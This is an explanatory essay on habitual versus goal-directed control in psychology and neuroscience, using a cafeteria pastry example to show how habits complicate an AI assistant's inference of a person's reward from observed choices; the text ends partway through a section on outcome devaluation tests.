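# Habitual and Goal-Directed Control: What Human Behavior Reveals About Reward

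## The systems that control behavior, and the assistant that must read them

Habitual and goal-directed control are two ways people and other animals select actions. Under goal-directed control, a person predicts an action's outcome and considers what that outcome is worth now. Under habitual control, a familiar situation triggers the action regardless of the outcome's current worth. Psychologists drew the distinction from experiments on animals working for food, and neuroscientists later described it mathematically. It matters for artificial intelligence because many designs for AI assistants have them learn what a person wants by watching what she does. If she acts from habit, her behavior may reflect what she wanted some time ago.

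Suppose an office worker picks up either a pastry or a piece of fruit from a cafeteria each morning. On a scale where higher is better for her, the pastry is worth 1.0 and the fruit 0.6, and for 60 mornings she takes the pastry. Then her taste changes, and the pastry drops to 0 while the fruit stays at 0.6. She knows this from the first bite, yet she takes the pastry on 8 of the next 10 mornings. An assistant that has watched all 70 mornings but cannot see these values has to order her breakfast. It could conclude that she still prefers the pastry, or that the last ten mornings are weak evidence of what she prefers, and the choices alone do not show which is right. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a paper on simulating daily human behavior, points out that the same action may come from goal-directed control, habit or both, and that people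 are often unaware of what triggers their habits.

### Reward, value and policy

Reward here means how good an outcome is for the person, expressed as a number. The assistant tries to infer this number. Reward does not mean money or bursts of dopamine, though some research uses the word for those too.

The value of an action is the total reward a person can expect to follow from it, including later reward, which most models discount somewhat. Walking into the cafeteria gives the worker no reward in itself, but during the first 60 mornings it has a value of 1.0, ignoring discounting, because a pastry follows. Once her taste changes, the value of walking in drops to 0.6, the reward from the best option still available there.

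A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Judging from the last ten mornings, the worker's policy seems to be to choose the pastry about 80% of the time. The assistant is trying to infer her reward from samples of her policy, so it needs a theory of how her reward produces her policy.

### Three controllers

A controller is a process in the brain that selects actions. Several can be active at once, and they can disagree.

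Goal-directed control is also called model-based control because it relies on an internal model of which situation follows from which action and what each outcome is worth. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe it as a mental simulation in which the person follows possible courses of action through the model and chooses the one with the best estimated result. For the worker, the simulation is short. Choosing pastry leads to eating a pastry, now worth 0, and choosing fruit leads to eating fruit, worth 0.6. If she plans, she switches to fruit as soon as she knows her taste has changed, without practice. The drawback is that the effort of searching grows quickly with the number of steps and branches to consider.

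Habit is harder to pin down. The standard computational account equates it with model-free learning, which keeps a single number for each action in each situation, the cached value, and corrects that number after each experience. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, use a simple version of the rule:

new value = old value + η × (reward received − old value)

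Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the stored value predicted. Suppose that η is 0.05 and that the cached value of taking the pastry starts at zero. After 60 pastries worth 1.0 each, it has risen to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.95. The change of taste does not alter this value, which contains no information about pastries or how they taste. It falls only when the person eats pastries that are now worth nothing to her, by 5% each time. It is 0.91 after one, 0.74 after five and 0.63 after eight, and after nine it is level with the value of the fruit. A worker who relies on cached values would go on taking pastries for a week or more after she had stopped liking them, and would then gradually stop. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* also mentions newer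 accounts that tie habit to repetition rather than to past reward, and the dispute is still open.

The third controller produces Pavlovian responses, which are built-in tendencies to approach whatever predicts good things and to withdraw from, or freeze at, whatever predicts bad ones, whether or not the response helps. The smell of baking has come before something good on 60 mornings, so it draws the worker toward the tray. It might do the same in a bakery she had never visited, where she would have no habit to follow. Dayan and colleagues give the human example of a dieter tempted by a cream bun. They propose that the dieter may only look shortsighted, because Pavlovian responses are directed at things within reach. A more common explanation is that people weigh the near future too heavily.

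O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, suggest that the brain keeps all of these systems because each makes a different trade-off between accuracy, speed, experience and computing effort. For example, a predator stalking its prey has time to plan, while the prey may not.

### Which controller acts when they disagree

On the morning after the worker's first bad pastry, her planner estimates the pastry's value at 0, while her cached value for it is 0.91. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that when the two estimates disagree, the brain uses whichever is less uncertain.

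In their model, planning and caching are two ways of estimating the value of each action. Each also yields a measure of its own uncertainty, the variance of the estimate. For every action, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance, then chooses among the actions according to those values. Uncertainty here means ignorance rather than chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but has no uncertainty of this kind about the odds.

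The balance shifts with practice because the two methods learn and compute differently. A planner makes full use of every experience, so a single discovery about what the cafeteria sells changes the estimated value of every action that leads there. A cache learns the value of an early action from the stored value of the situation that comes next, so information about the outcome takes many repetitions to reach early actions. The planner's estimates are therefore more certain at first. Both methods' uncertainty shrinks with practice, though never to zero, because the world may change and make old experience outdated. But planning has another source of error that practice does not remove. Nobody can follow every branch of a large tree of possibilities, and the shortcuts add noise at each step of the search, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. For an action some steps away from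 its reward, the cache's estimate eventually becomes more certain than the planner's, and control passes to habit.

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food tray to collect a pellet. With long training, the cache took over the lever press, while the planner kept control of the last step, entering the tray. The result fits experiments in which moderately trained rats press less once the food has lost its appeal, whereas extensively trained rats keep pressing. Habit also looks better in this account than in theories where an impulsive system interferes with a rational one, because both controllers serve the same ends. For most of two months, the worker's cached value was a good estimate that took little computation, and then it went out of date.

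The pastry is an awkward case for this theory, however. Rats that choose between two actions with two different foods remain sensitive to what the foods are worth even after long training, and the worker has just such a choice. Daw and colleagues explain that experience is spread thinly over more actions, but this hardly applies to someone who took the pastry 60 times in a row. A more serious difficulty is that reaching for a pastry is one step from eating it, where planning should be most reliable. Perhaps the habit is the earlier act of turning toward the pastry counter, or perhaps she is distracted by a phone call, like the person in Drummond and Niv's example who has moved house and, deep in conversation with a friend, makes the turn for the old address. In a companion chapter, *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) also argue that experiencing an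 outcome in its devalued state makes the planner's estimate of its new worth more certain and so helps the planner regain control. The worker gets that experience with every bad pastry. The theory can easily explain a few mornings of habit but not eight out of ten, so an assistant should not take 60 repetitions as proof that habit controls the choice.

### Inferring reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies the method's key assumption, which is that the behavior is optimal, or nearly so, for the reward in question. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same behavior, so a common approach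 is Bayesian. The assistant starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The assistant therefore needs a model of the person that gives the probability of each action under each reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model the assistant. In their assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which is the human's. The human knows the reward function, while the robot starts with only a prior distribution over possible reward functions and learns more from what the human does. Because the robot earns reward only by giving the human what the human wants, it has a reason to find out what that is, and the human has a reason to teach it, even if teaching means acting less efficiently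 for a while. The worker might mention that she has gone off pastries, or the assistant might ask. The assistant still needs a model of the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) stresses that an assistant with a poor model of how people communicate could perform badly with real people. In the mathematics of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), how the robot's belief changes after an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done had the reward been different. Eight pastries in ten mornings are strong evidence that the worker likes them if she would have switched to fruit on losing her taste for them, but no evidence if she would have kept choosing them anyway.

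### The choice rule and the planner inside it

Most work on reward inference fills the gap with one formula, the Boltzmann rule. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) credits it to work by Luce in 1959, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with learning from people's ratings of AI outputs, still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The probability of an action a in a situation s is

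P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and β, the rationality parameter, says how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, she always takes the best option. In between she makes mistakes, and the costlier a mistake is, the less often she makes it. The size of β means something only relative to the scale of the rewards: doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities as they were.

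With two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their values. If β is 10 and the pastry leads the fruit by 0.4, the worker should take the pastry on 98% of mornings, with about a one-in-three chance of taking it 60 mornings in a row. After her taste changes, the pastry trails by 0.6, and the rule predicts that she will take it about once in 400 mornings. If the assistant sees her take it on 8 mornings out of 10 and trusts the rule, it has to revise its estimate of her reward. The difference that best fits an 80% share is ln 4 / 10, or about 0.14 in the pastry's favor. If the assistant knows that the fruit is worth 0.6, it will value the pastry at 0.74, when the true value is 0. Lowering β does not correct this error. For any β of zero or more, the rule gives the worse of two options a probability of at most one half, so on this model somebody who picks the pastry most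 of the time probably likes it better.

The error comes from the value that goes into the formula. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes the usual procedure, the planner-only model, in which every action comes from a planner that takes the person's reward function, computes the value of each action by looking ahead, and then chooses with some noise. Daw and colleagues use the same exponential rule in their simulated brain, but there Q can come from either controller. If the worker's cached values go into the rule, with β still at 10, η at 0.05 and the fruit's cached value fixed at 0.6, she takes the pastry on about 8 of the 10 mornings on average, although it is worth nothing to her.

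The parameter β cannot represent this, because it describes noise, while an outdated value pushes choices in one direction. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various systematic biases and had a program infer their rewards from their behavior. When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. When it had the right model of the bias, many biases made behavior more informative than perfect rationality would have. The biases they studied, including optimism, shortsightedness and loss aversion, all alter a planner's calculation. They did not study habit, so their result shows how badly a wrong model can distort the inferred rewards, but it doesn't measure the error in the worker's case.

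### How the question reached AI alignment

*The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, was an early statement of this problem within AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it while running a research organization on the risks of advanced AI. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and someone who has one chooses to maximize the expected number. Human choices break the consistency rules that such a person would obey. The post suggested that this may be because three systems that value options separately all influence choice.

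The three controllers described above came from a 2011 chapter by Peter Dayan, who also co-wrote the arbitration theory. Dayan illustrated the model-free one with an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese. If someone then poisons the cheese, the system still favors the lever, because it stores nothing about cheese that learning of the poison could change. Dayan also noted that the three systems can recommend different actions even if they share a single utility function for outcomes. Inconsistent choices therefore do not prove that a person has inconsistent wants.

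Muehlhauser asked whether the planning system might hold something close to a utility function, obscured because two systems that need less computation also influence behavior. The answer mattered for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Such an AI would have a much easier task if it could read one system and disregard the others. Muehlhauser leaned toward that view, with reservations, and conceded that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine or whether the planner uses a coherent utility function at all. The pastry example sets the reward at 0, which assumes that the worker's planner has the correct value. An assistant that watches a real person isn't given the reward, and has to work out whether her planner alone reflects what she wants or whether the other two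 systems also reflect some of it.

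## Deciding what a habit stores: past rewards or past repetitions

Whether the worker's habit reflects anything she wants depends on what she learned during the 60 mornings when she liked pastries. If she stored how good they were, her habit is an out-of-date record of her reward. If she stored only that she took them, the habit holds no information about reward, and an assistant would have to look elsewhere for her reasons. Psychologists have not settled what habits store. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the most common view in psychology, that a habit links a situation directly to a response, and three alternatives: cached values, sequences of actions learned as a unit, and habits that remain under the control of goals.

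### Two rules that agree until the reward changes

With Q for the cached value of an action and r for the reward received, the model-free rule from the previous section is:

Q becomes Q + η(r − Q)

Repetition strength, H, follows a rule of the same form with no reward in it:

H becomes H + η(A − H)

Here A is 1 for the action the person has just taken and 0 for every other available action. Pauli and colleagues, in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, treat this as Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the things it connects are active together, and combine it with reward learning. *Habits without values* goes further and presents a model in which habits develop directly from the strengthening of recent actions.

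Edward Thorndike proposed both ideas more than a century ago. His law of effect holds that people repeat actions that led to good outcomes, and his law of exercise holds that they repeat what they have done before, regardless of reward. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) note in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* that the law of effect became a foundation of reinforcement learning, while the law of exercise is much less well known. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that equating habit with model-free learning conflicts with a long line of psychological research, both early and recent, in which repetition forms habits whether or not a reward follows.

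For the worker, suppose both stores start at zero and η is 0.1, twice the rate used earlier. On each of the first 60 mornings, r and A are both 1, so the two rules give identical updates. Both stores reach 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.998, so nobody could tell from watching her which one she had.

They start to differ when her taste changes. Each worthless pastry now multiplies the cached value by 0.9, lowering it to 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.65 and then 0.59. If the fruit's cached value stays at 0.6 and she always takes the option with the higher value, she switches after five bad pastries. The pastry's cached value then stays at 0.59, because only taking more pastries could change it. Her behavior has changed, but the cached value is still far too high for an outcome that is worth nothing to her.

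Repetition strength does not fall while she keeps taking pastries, because each bad one still counts as a repetition and moves H slightly closer to 1. Something other than the habit has to make her take fruit, such as her planner intervening or the cafeteria running out of pastries for a week. On each fruit morning, the pastry's strength shrinks by a tenth, while the fruit's strength climbs from zero. The pastry is still ahead after six such mornings, at 0.53 to 0.47, and fruit overtakes it after the seventh, at 0.52 to 0.48.

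An assistant could learn different things from these two stores. A cached value is a weighted average of past rewards in which recent ones count most. At this learning rate the last 20 pastries carry 88% of the weight, so an assistant that knew a cached value was behind the choice could conclude that pastries had been rewarding for her over roughly that period. Repetition strength is the same kind of average, taken over her choices. An assistant that has watched every morning could calculate it without knowing anything about her reward, so one more pastry adds nothing to what it knows about her reward. The informative mornings are those that repetition does not explain, including the first few, before she had a habit, and the two among the last ten when she took fruit.

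The cached value fell within a week and repetition strength did not, so how long a habit survives can help tell them apart, but only if the person feels the loss right after acting. Suppose that pastries still taste as good as ever, but a doctor tells the worker that they are damaging her health, and that with the later harm included they are worth nothing to her. Her immediate reward is still 1.0, so the prediction error is close to zero and the cached value barely changes. The doctor's report doesn't change it either, because the rule updates the value only when she experiences taking the action. Harm that arrives years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else she has eaten, will hardly register. Melnikoff and colleagues note that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit and fewer than one in ten succeed each year. Those figures fit repetition strength, but they fit cached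 values equally well, because a cigarette gives its pleasure at once and does its damage later.

### Routines that run as a unit

Taking the pastry may be one step in a routine, though both rules treat it as a separate choice. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) propose that goal-directed control chooses a goal and then a habit that will reach it. A habit, in their account, is a learned sequence of actions that runs quickly once triggered. For example, someone who makes tea every day decides to make tea but doesn't decide each time to put the teabag in the pot before the water.

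The worker's routine might be to enter the cafeteria, fill a coffee cup, take a pastry from the tray beside the machine and pay. If she runs through this as a unit, starting it is evidence that she now wants something it provides, which could be the coffee. The pastry is in the sequence because she liked pastries when she planned it. An assistant inferring her present reward should then rely on her decision to start the routine and give little weight to the individual steps. It could also look for breaks in the routine. If somebody moved the coffee machine to another room, she would have to put the sequence together again, and her next choice of food ought to be better evidence of her taste.

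Repetition can also strengthen whole sequences. Legler and colleagues had 70 people steer a character across a small grid, four moves at a time, to collect a number of points as close as possible to a target. The target changed from trial to trial, so the best route changed too. The researchers compared models of the choices, and the best one multiplied two quantities:

P(sequence | reward) ∝ P(reward | sequence) × P(sequence)

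The first term on the right favors routes expected to score well. The second grows with the number of times the person has already taken a route, regardless of what it earned. People differed considerably in how much repetition influenced their choices. Legler and colleagues state that they did not set out to test habit formation, and a route practiced for an hour is very different from a morning routine. But their result shows that expected reward and repetition can both influence the same choice, so an assistant may have to attribute a person's choice of breakfast partly to each.

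Chunked sequences and cached values may also coexist. According to Melnikoff and colleagues, Morris and Cushman found signs of both using an adapted version of the two-step task, a laboratory choice task designed to separate planning from model-free learning.

### Whether habits still serve a goal

The planner-only model could also be right if the worker is pursuing a goal that the assistant has overlooked. The psychologists Kruglanski and Szumowska argued in 2020 that "all human actions are driven by specific goals", including habits. They describe a professor who walks up to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. In their view, his old goal of using that entrance overrides his newer one. Melnikoff and colleagues summarize a proposal by Bernhard Hommel that gives a more definite goal. He suggests that people generally want to act quickly and easily,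 which practiced actions let them do.

If this is right, the worker's pastries are evidence of present reward, though the reward need not come from the pastry itself. A planner would prefer the pastry only if whatever else comes with it is worth more than the 0.6 the worker would get from fruit. If that other reward is the ease of not having to choose, an assistant that orders her breakfast provides it with either food, so it should still order the fruit.

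In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply that nobody could refute the general claim, because a defender can suggest another goal however many an experimenter rules out. They quote Jan De Houwer, who concedes this drawback even though he favors a goal-based view.

Claims about specific goals can be tested, and Wood and colleagues review several tests that went against them. In one, hungry people practiced choosing carrots whenever a certain abstract image appeared on a screen. Those with a lot of practice later chose carrots over M&Ms more often when the image was present, and an abstract image seems unlikely to change anyone's eating goals. In another, experimenters showed frequent runners the names of places where they usually ran, too briefly for them to notice. The runners then recognized words such as "jogging" faster. Flashing people's own reasons for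 running sped up recognition in occasional runners but not in frequent ones.

The exchange over popcorn is less decisive. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it, and neither hunger nor liking explained the effect. De Houwer suggested that popcorn might be a valued part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues replied that people who valued the stale popcorn would have reported liking it more. But someone can value a ritual without enjoying the taste, so this reply doesn't rule out De Houwer's suggestion.

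Wood and colleagues also reexamined three experiments by De Houwer's team. Participants had learned which key to press for each of several pictures of fruit, and they switched keys when they heard that the scoring had changed. De Houwer's team took this as a sign that participants had been guided by the goal of earning points throughout. However, response times that nobody had reported before were longer for the items designed to build habits, as though participants first had to suppress the old response. The delay faded over the next 36 trials. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because participants had practiced all the items extensively and may have formed habits for the others too.

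On balance, the evidence suggests that habits can run without the goals that researchers have thought to measure. Such habits can still serve a person's goals. A driver's seatbelt habit keeps her safe whether or not she thinks about safety. Habits and goals can also shape the same choice. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which preferences for the available options build up until one crosses a threshold. Repetition gives the usual option a head start, and present goals determine how fast each preference grows. A strong habit therefore leaves goals little time to affect the outcome. If people work this way, an assistant should infer less about what the worker wants from her quick choices than from those she hesitates over.

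### Mistakes that people repeat

This evidence doesn't show whether the head start comes from past reward or past repetition. The two usually occur together, so researchers need a task that separates them. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analyzed seven datasets from such a task. They covered 594 people, including children as young as eight and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, participants saw one picture at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for it. The feedback was always truthful, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. The number of pictures to learn at once, called the set size, varied from two to six.

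Set size matters because working memory, the capacity to keep a few things actively in mind, can hold two pictures easily, but six are too many. Participants were close to perfect with small sets and improved only gradually with large ones. Earlier models attributed the gradual improvement to model-free learning, which is slow but has no such capacity limit.

Collins tested that explanation by looking at mistakes. Every picture had two wrong keys. Each time a participant pressed one, Collins counted how often that participant had already pressed each of the two for that picture. Someone who learns from reward should mostly make the mistake she has made less often, because every failure lowers the value of the key she pressed. Participants did this with small sets. With six pictures, the difference disappeared in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, it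 reversed late in learning with large sets, and participants tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

No combination of working memory and model-free learning reproduced this pattern. Collins tried versions in which the model-free part ignored failures completely, but working memory still steered the simulated people away from their old mistakes, even in large sets. Some other process had to be leading real people to repeat theirs. Collins therefore let the slow process give "incorrect" a value between 0 and 1. In the best model, this value was 1, the same as for "correct", so the slow process strengthens whichever key the person presses, right or wrong. Working memory plus this habit process fitted the choices better than working memory plus reward learning in all six datasets, and also in the seventh, where 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials.

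Collins's habit rule is the same as the repetition rule above, except that it strengthens the action taken without weakening the others. If the pastry's strength did not fade on the mornings when the worker took fruit, fruit would need 61 mornings to overtake it instead of seven. Whether unused habits fade, and how fast, is therefore as important to an assistant as whether habits store reward.

The process may also be somewhat sensitive to outcomes. In the winning model for the six main datasets, a wrong answer can strengthen a key more slowly than a right one, by a factor fitted to each person, which could let in some information about reward. Collins also does not rule out a contribution from ordinary reward learning. A model that added it as a third process reproduced the mistakes too, but did not improve the fit.

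### Why repetition can look like value learning

If an outcome-blind process does so much of the work, it is fair to ask why decades of experiments seemed to show people learning values. Collins's answer lies in how the two processes combine. The probability of pressing a key is

P(key) = w × P_memory(key) + (1 − w) × P_habit(key)

where w is the weight on working memory. It stays constant up to the person's capacity and then falls in proportion to set size, so someone with a capacity of three pictures relies on memory half as much with six pictures as with three.

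On its own, the habit process repeats whatever it has done before and performs at chance. With working memory, a participant remembers that a key worked a moment ago and presses it again, and the habit process records the repetition. The correct key soon becomes the one she has pressed most, so it has the greatest repetition strength, just as it would have the highest cached value if the habit process stored past rewards.

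Collins simulated this with two options that paid off with probabilities p and 1 − p, over 50 choices. Even when working memory had only half the weight, the habit process's preferences came to depend on p much as a reward learner's would. A two-option task could not have exposed the difference, because it has only one wrong choice and so cannot show which mistakes people avoid. The worker's first 60 mornings cannot expose it either, because she kept taking the pastry because it was good, and her record of choices was therefore identical to her record of rewards.

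Like Collins's study, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separated repetition from reward in people, by varying how often they made a response independently of what it was worth. More frequent choices in training led to stronger habits at test. Habit strength measured this way had little relation to measures based on value, so the word "habit" may well cover two tendencies that vary separately from person to person.

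### A dopamine signal for repetition in mice

To keep track of repetitions, a brain needs a signal that updates the record. In the repetition rule, that signal is A − H, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. Theorists had proposed that dopamine might carry such a signal, called the action prediction error, as well as the reward prediction error, r − Q. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this dopamine signal in mice.

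Their mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and went to the left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. The team measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. The rise shrank as the mouse learned the task and the sound came to predict the movement. It grew again when the experimenters replaced the familiar sound with white noise and the mouse made the same movement. Dopamine in the tail did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected, whereas dopamine in another part of the striatum responded to such surprises as a reward prediction error should.

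When the team destroyed the tail of the striatum before training, mice learned more slowly and never became as good at the task. Destroying only the dopamine neurons leading to it had the same effect. In other mice, the researchers used light to release dopamine there at the moment of choice. Over a session, these mice increasingly chose the side paired with the release, but the release did not affect the choice during which it occurred. It seems to have made the mice more likely to repeat the action later without triggering the action itself. Releasing dopamine at the moment of the outcome did not shift their preference.

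Control appeared to shift with practice. Interfering with cells in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in training. The effect began to grow consistently once mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time, and shutting the region down in expert mice impaired their performance. A computer model behaved similarly. Its repetition system could not learn the task by itself, but a reward learner paired with it learned faster than a reward learner alone. As in Collins's account, reward selects the action at first and repetition then preserves it. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that associations formed this way indirectly reflect long-term value, because the animals first repeated the actions to get reward.

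Researchers don't yet know whether habits depend on the signal. *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), an announcement from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, reports that team leader Marcus Stephenson-Jones thinks they have found the mechanism responsible for habits, and that the team is now testing whether habits need the signal. A direct test would make the reward worthless to well-trained mice and check whether those without the signal give up sooner.

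In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, Nathaniel Daw points out another gap in the evidence. When an animal expects juice and gets none, its reward signal drops. An action prediction error should likewise drop when an animal withholds an action that the situation predicts, and Daw would find the case more conclusive if the team showed this. Stephenson-Jones doubts that such a test would give a clear result, because holding back a movement often means tensing muscles, which may itself trigger the signal. The same region also responds to threats, and nobody yet knows how the two functions are related.

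### Rewards that people remember

People may remember their rewards in some form other than one running value per action. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time between 1 and 100 points. They measured how well various models predicted the choices of participants whose data had not been used to train the models. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

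The best conventional model kept a cached value for each option and added a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. It predicted 60.6% of choices. A neural network with no restrictions on how it used the history of choices and payoffs predicted 68.3%. To find out where the conventional model fell short, Eckstein and colleagues relaxed its assumptions one at a time. Letting a network learn its own update rule, while still keeping one value per option, raised accuracy only to 60.8%. Allowing each update to depend on the other options as well raised it to 65.4%. Adding a richer memory of past rewards and a separate memory of past actions raised it to 68.3%, matching the unrestricted network.

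So the conventional model's weakness was in what it stored, as one pattern in the choices shows. Suppose two options each just gave 60 points, but on the previous try the first gave 40 and the second gave 80. The second has the higher running average, but people were more likely to stay with an option like the first, as if they expected the rise to continue.

Like Collins's results, these suggest that a single cached value per action describes human learning poorly. They are more encouraging for an assistant trying to infer reward, because participants made extensive use of both recent and distant payoffs. Participants also repeated their choices, in runs averaging about seven, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. But constantly changing payoffs give people a reason to keep paying attention, and 150 trials give a habit little time to form. The team also fitted one network to all participants,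 so part of the network's advantage may come from detecting differences between people rather than describing how each person learns.

### From short tasks to lifelong habits

Collins's participants saw each picture at most 15 times and then never needed it again, so what they learned was not a habit in the everyday sense. The study gives good reason to doubt that slow improvement must come from stored rewards, as was usually assumed, but it doesn't show that a 20-year habit contains no trace of reward.

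Laboratory tasks could understate or overstate the role of repetition. Wood and colleagues argue that they tend to hide habits, because participants have few possible responses, enough time, an incentive to do well and no phone to distract them, and experimenters can rarely include enough repetitions to build a strong habit. If an outcome-blind process already shows up after a dozen key presses, it might be far stronger after thousands of repetitions in daily life. That is an extrapolation, though, and other findings suggest that reward matters. Collins mentions experiments that tested people again much later, when working memory could no longer help, and found results consistent with ordinary reward learning. Melnikoff and colleagues report a study of everyday behavior in which people performed actions more automatically the more often they repeated them and the more rewarding the actions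 were, though this result is ambiguous because people repeat what they enjoy.

The mouse results provide a plausible mechanism and some reason to expect it in people. Primates have a counterpart to the tail of the striatum, and Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that associations stored there last more than 100 days without reinforcement. But turning left at a low tone is much simpler than most human habits, and the experiments did not establish whether the mice had formed habits.

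For now, an assistant should keep both possibilities open. If the worker's habit stores past rewards, her taking a pastry on eight of ten mornings is some evidence that she used to enjoy pastries. If it stores repetitions, her choices show only that she used to take pastries, and the assistant needs to know how she started. She may have tried everything on the counter in her first week and liked the pastry best, or the fruit delivery may have come late that month and left her nothing else to take. After 60 mornings her repetition strength would be the same in either case, and an assistant that arrived after the first week has no record of how the habit began.

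## Testing for habit by changing what an outcome is worth

Neither cached values nor repetition strength changes when a person merely finds out that an outcome has lost its worth, so experimenters can test for habits without knowing which of the two a habit depends on. The standard method is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters lower the worth of an outcome and check whether the action that earns it declines.

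### The procedure and the reasons for its steps

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test with rats in the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, in the rat's home cage, the experimenter makes the pellets worth less to it, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. The rat then goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses. A rat that presses less must know that the lever produces pellets and be taking into account what they are worth to it now.

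Experimenters devalue the food away from the lever. Otherwise, a rat could press, eat and then feel sick, and the prediction error would lower its cached value for pressing, so it would slow down without any planning. The lever delivers nothing during the test for the same reason. Any animal eventually stops pressing when it gets no food, so experimenters also need a comparison, such as a second action that used to earn a food the rat still wants. A rat that is planning should cut back more on the action whose food has lost its appeal.

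The timing of the test also matters. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats learned two actions for two foods and then had an hour of free access to one of the foods. They pressed less for that food when tested immediately or two hours later. After five hours they still ate less of it but no longer pressed less for it. All the rats had learned the actions in the same way, so a delay alone can make behavior look habitual.

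Adams found that extensively trained rats kept pressing for a devalued food, while moderately trained rats pressed less. This became the classic evidence that practice turns planned actions into habits, although Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

By these standards, the worker's ten mornings are a poor test, because every bad pastry lowers her cached value. Suppose instead that she stops liking pastries over a weekend at a friend's house, and the assistant knows it. With the earlier figures (a learning rate of 0.05 and a β of 10), her chance of taking the pastry on Monday would be 97% if she relied on cached values and about 1 in 400 if she planned. Seeing her take a single pastry would therefore favor habit over planning by almost 400 to one. But the calculation depends on the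 assistant being right that her taste has changed.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A related test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome's worth alone and changes whether the action is needed to get it. The cafeteria might start leaving a free pastry on the desk of anyone who hasn't taken one. A worker who still liked pastries and planned her mornings would stop reaching for them. The usual measure of the link is

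ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained students to press a key for coins. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and waiting never did, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but waiting now earned them 90% of the time, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute block with one opportunity per second, pressing every second would earn about 72 rewards on average, and never pressing would earn 108. People with a strong habit should keep pressing even though waiting would earn them more.

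This test separates habit from goal-directed control less clearly than devaluation does, because rewards continue during it. The cached value of pressing doesn't change, but the cached value of waiting rises in anyone who pauses long enough to collect free coins, so a model-free learner would eventually stop pressing too. The two tests may also depend on different processes. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to a broken contingency but left them sensitive to devaluation.

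### One day of training or three

For years, only one laboratory experiment had shown people becoming more habitual with more training. In that 2009 experiment, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people lie in a brain scanner and press keys for two snacks, each signaled by a different abstract image. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. When tested afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

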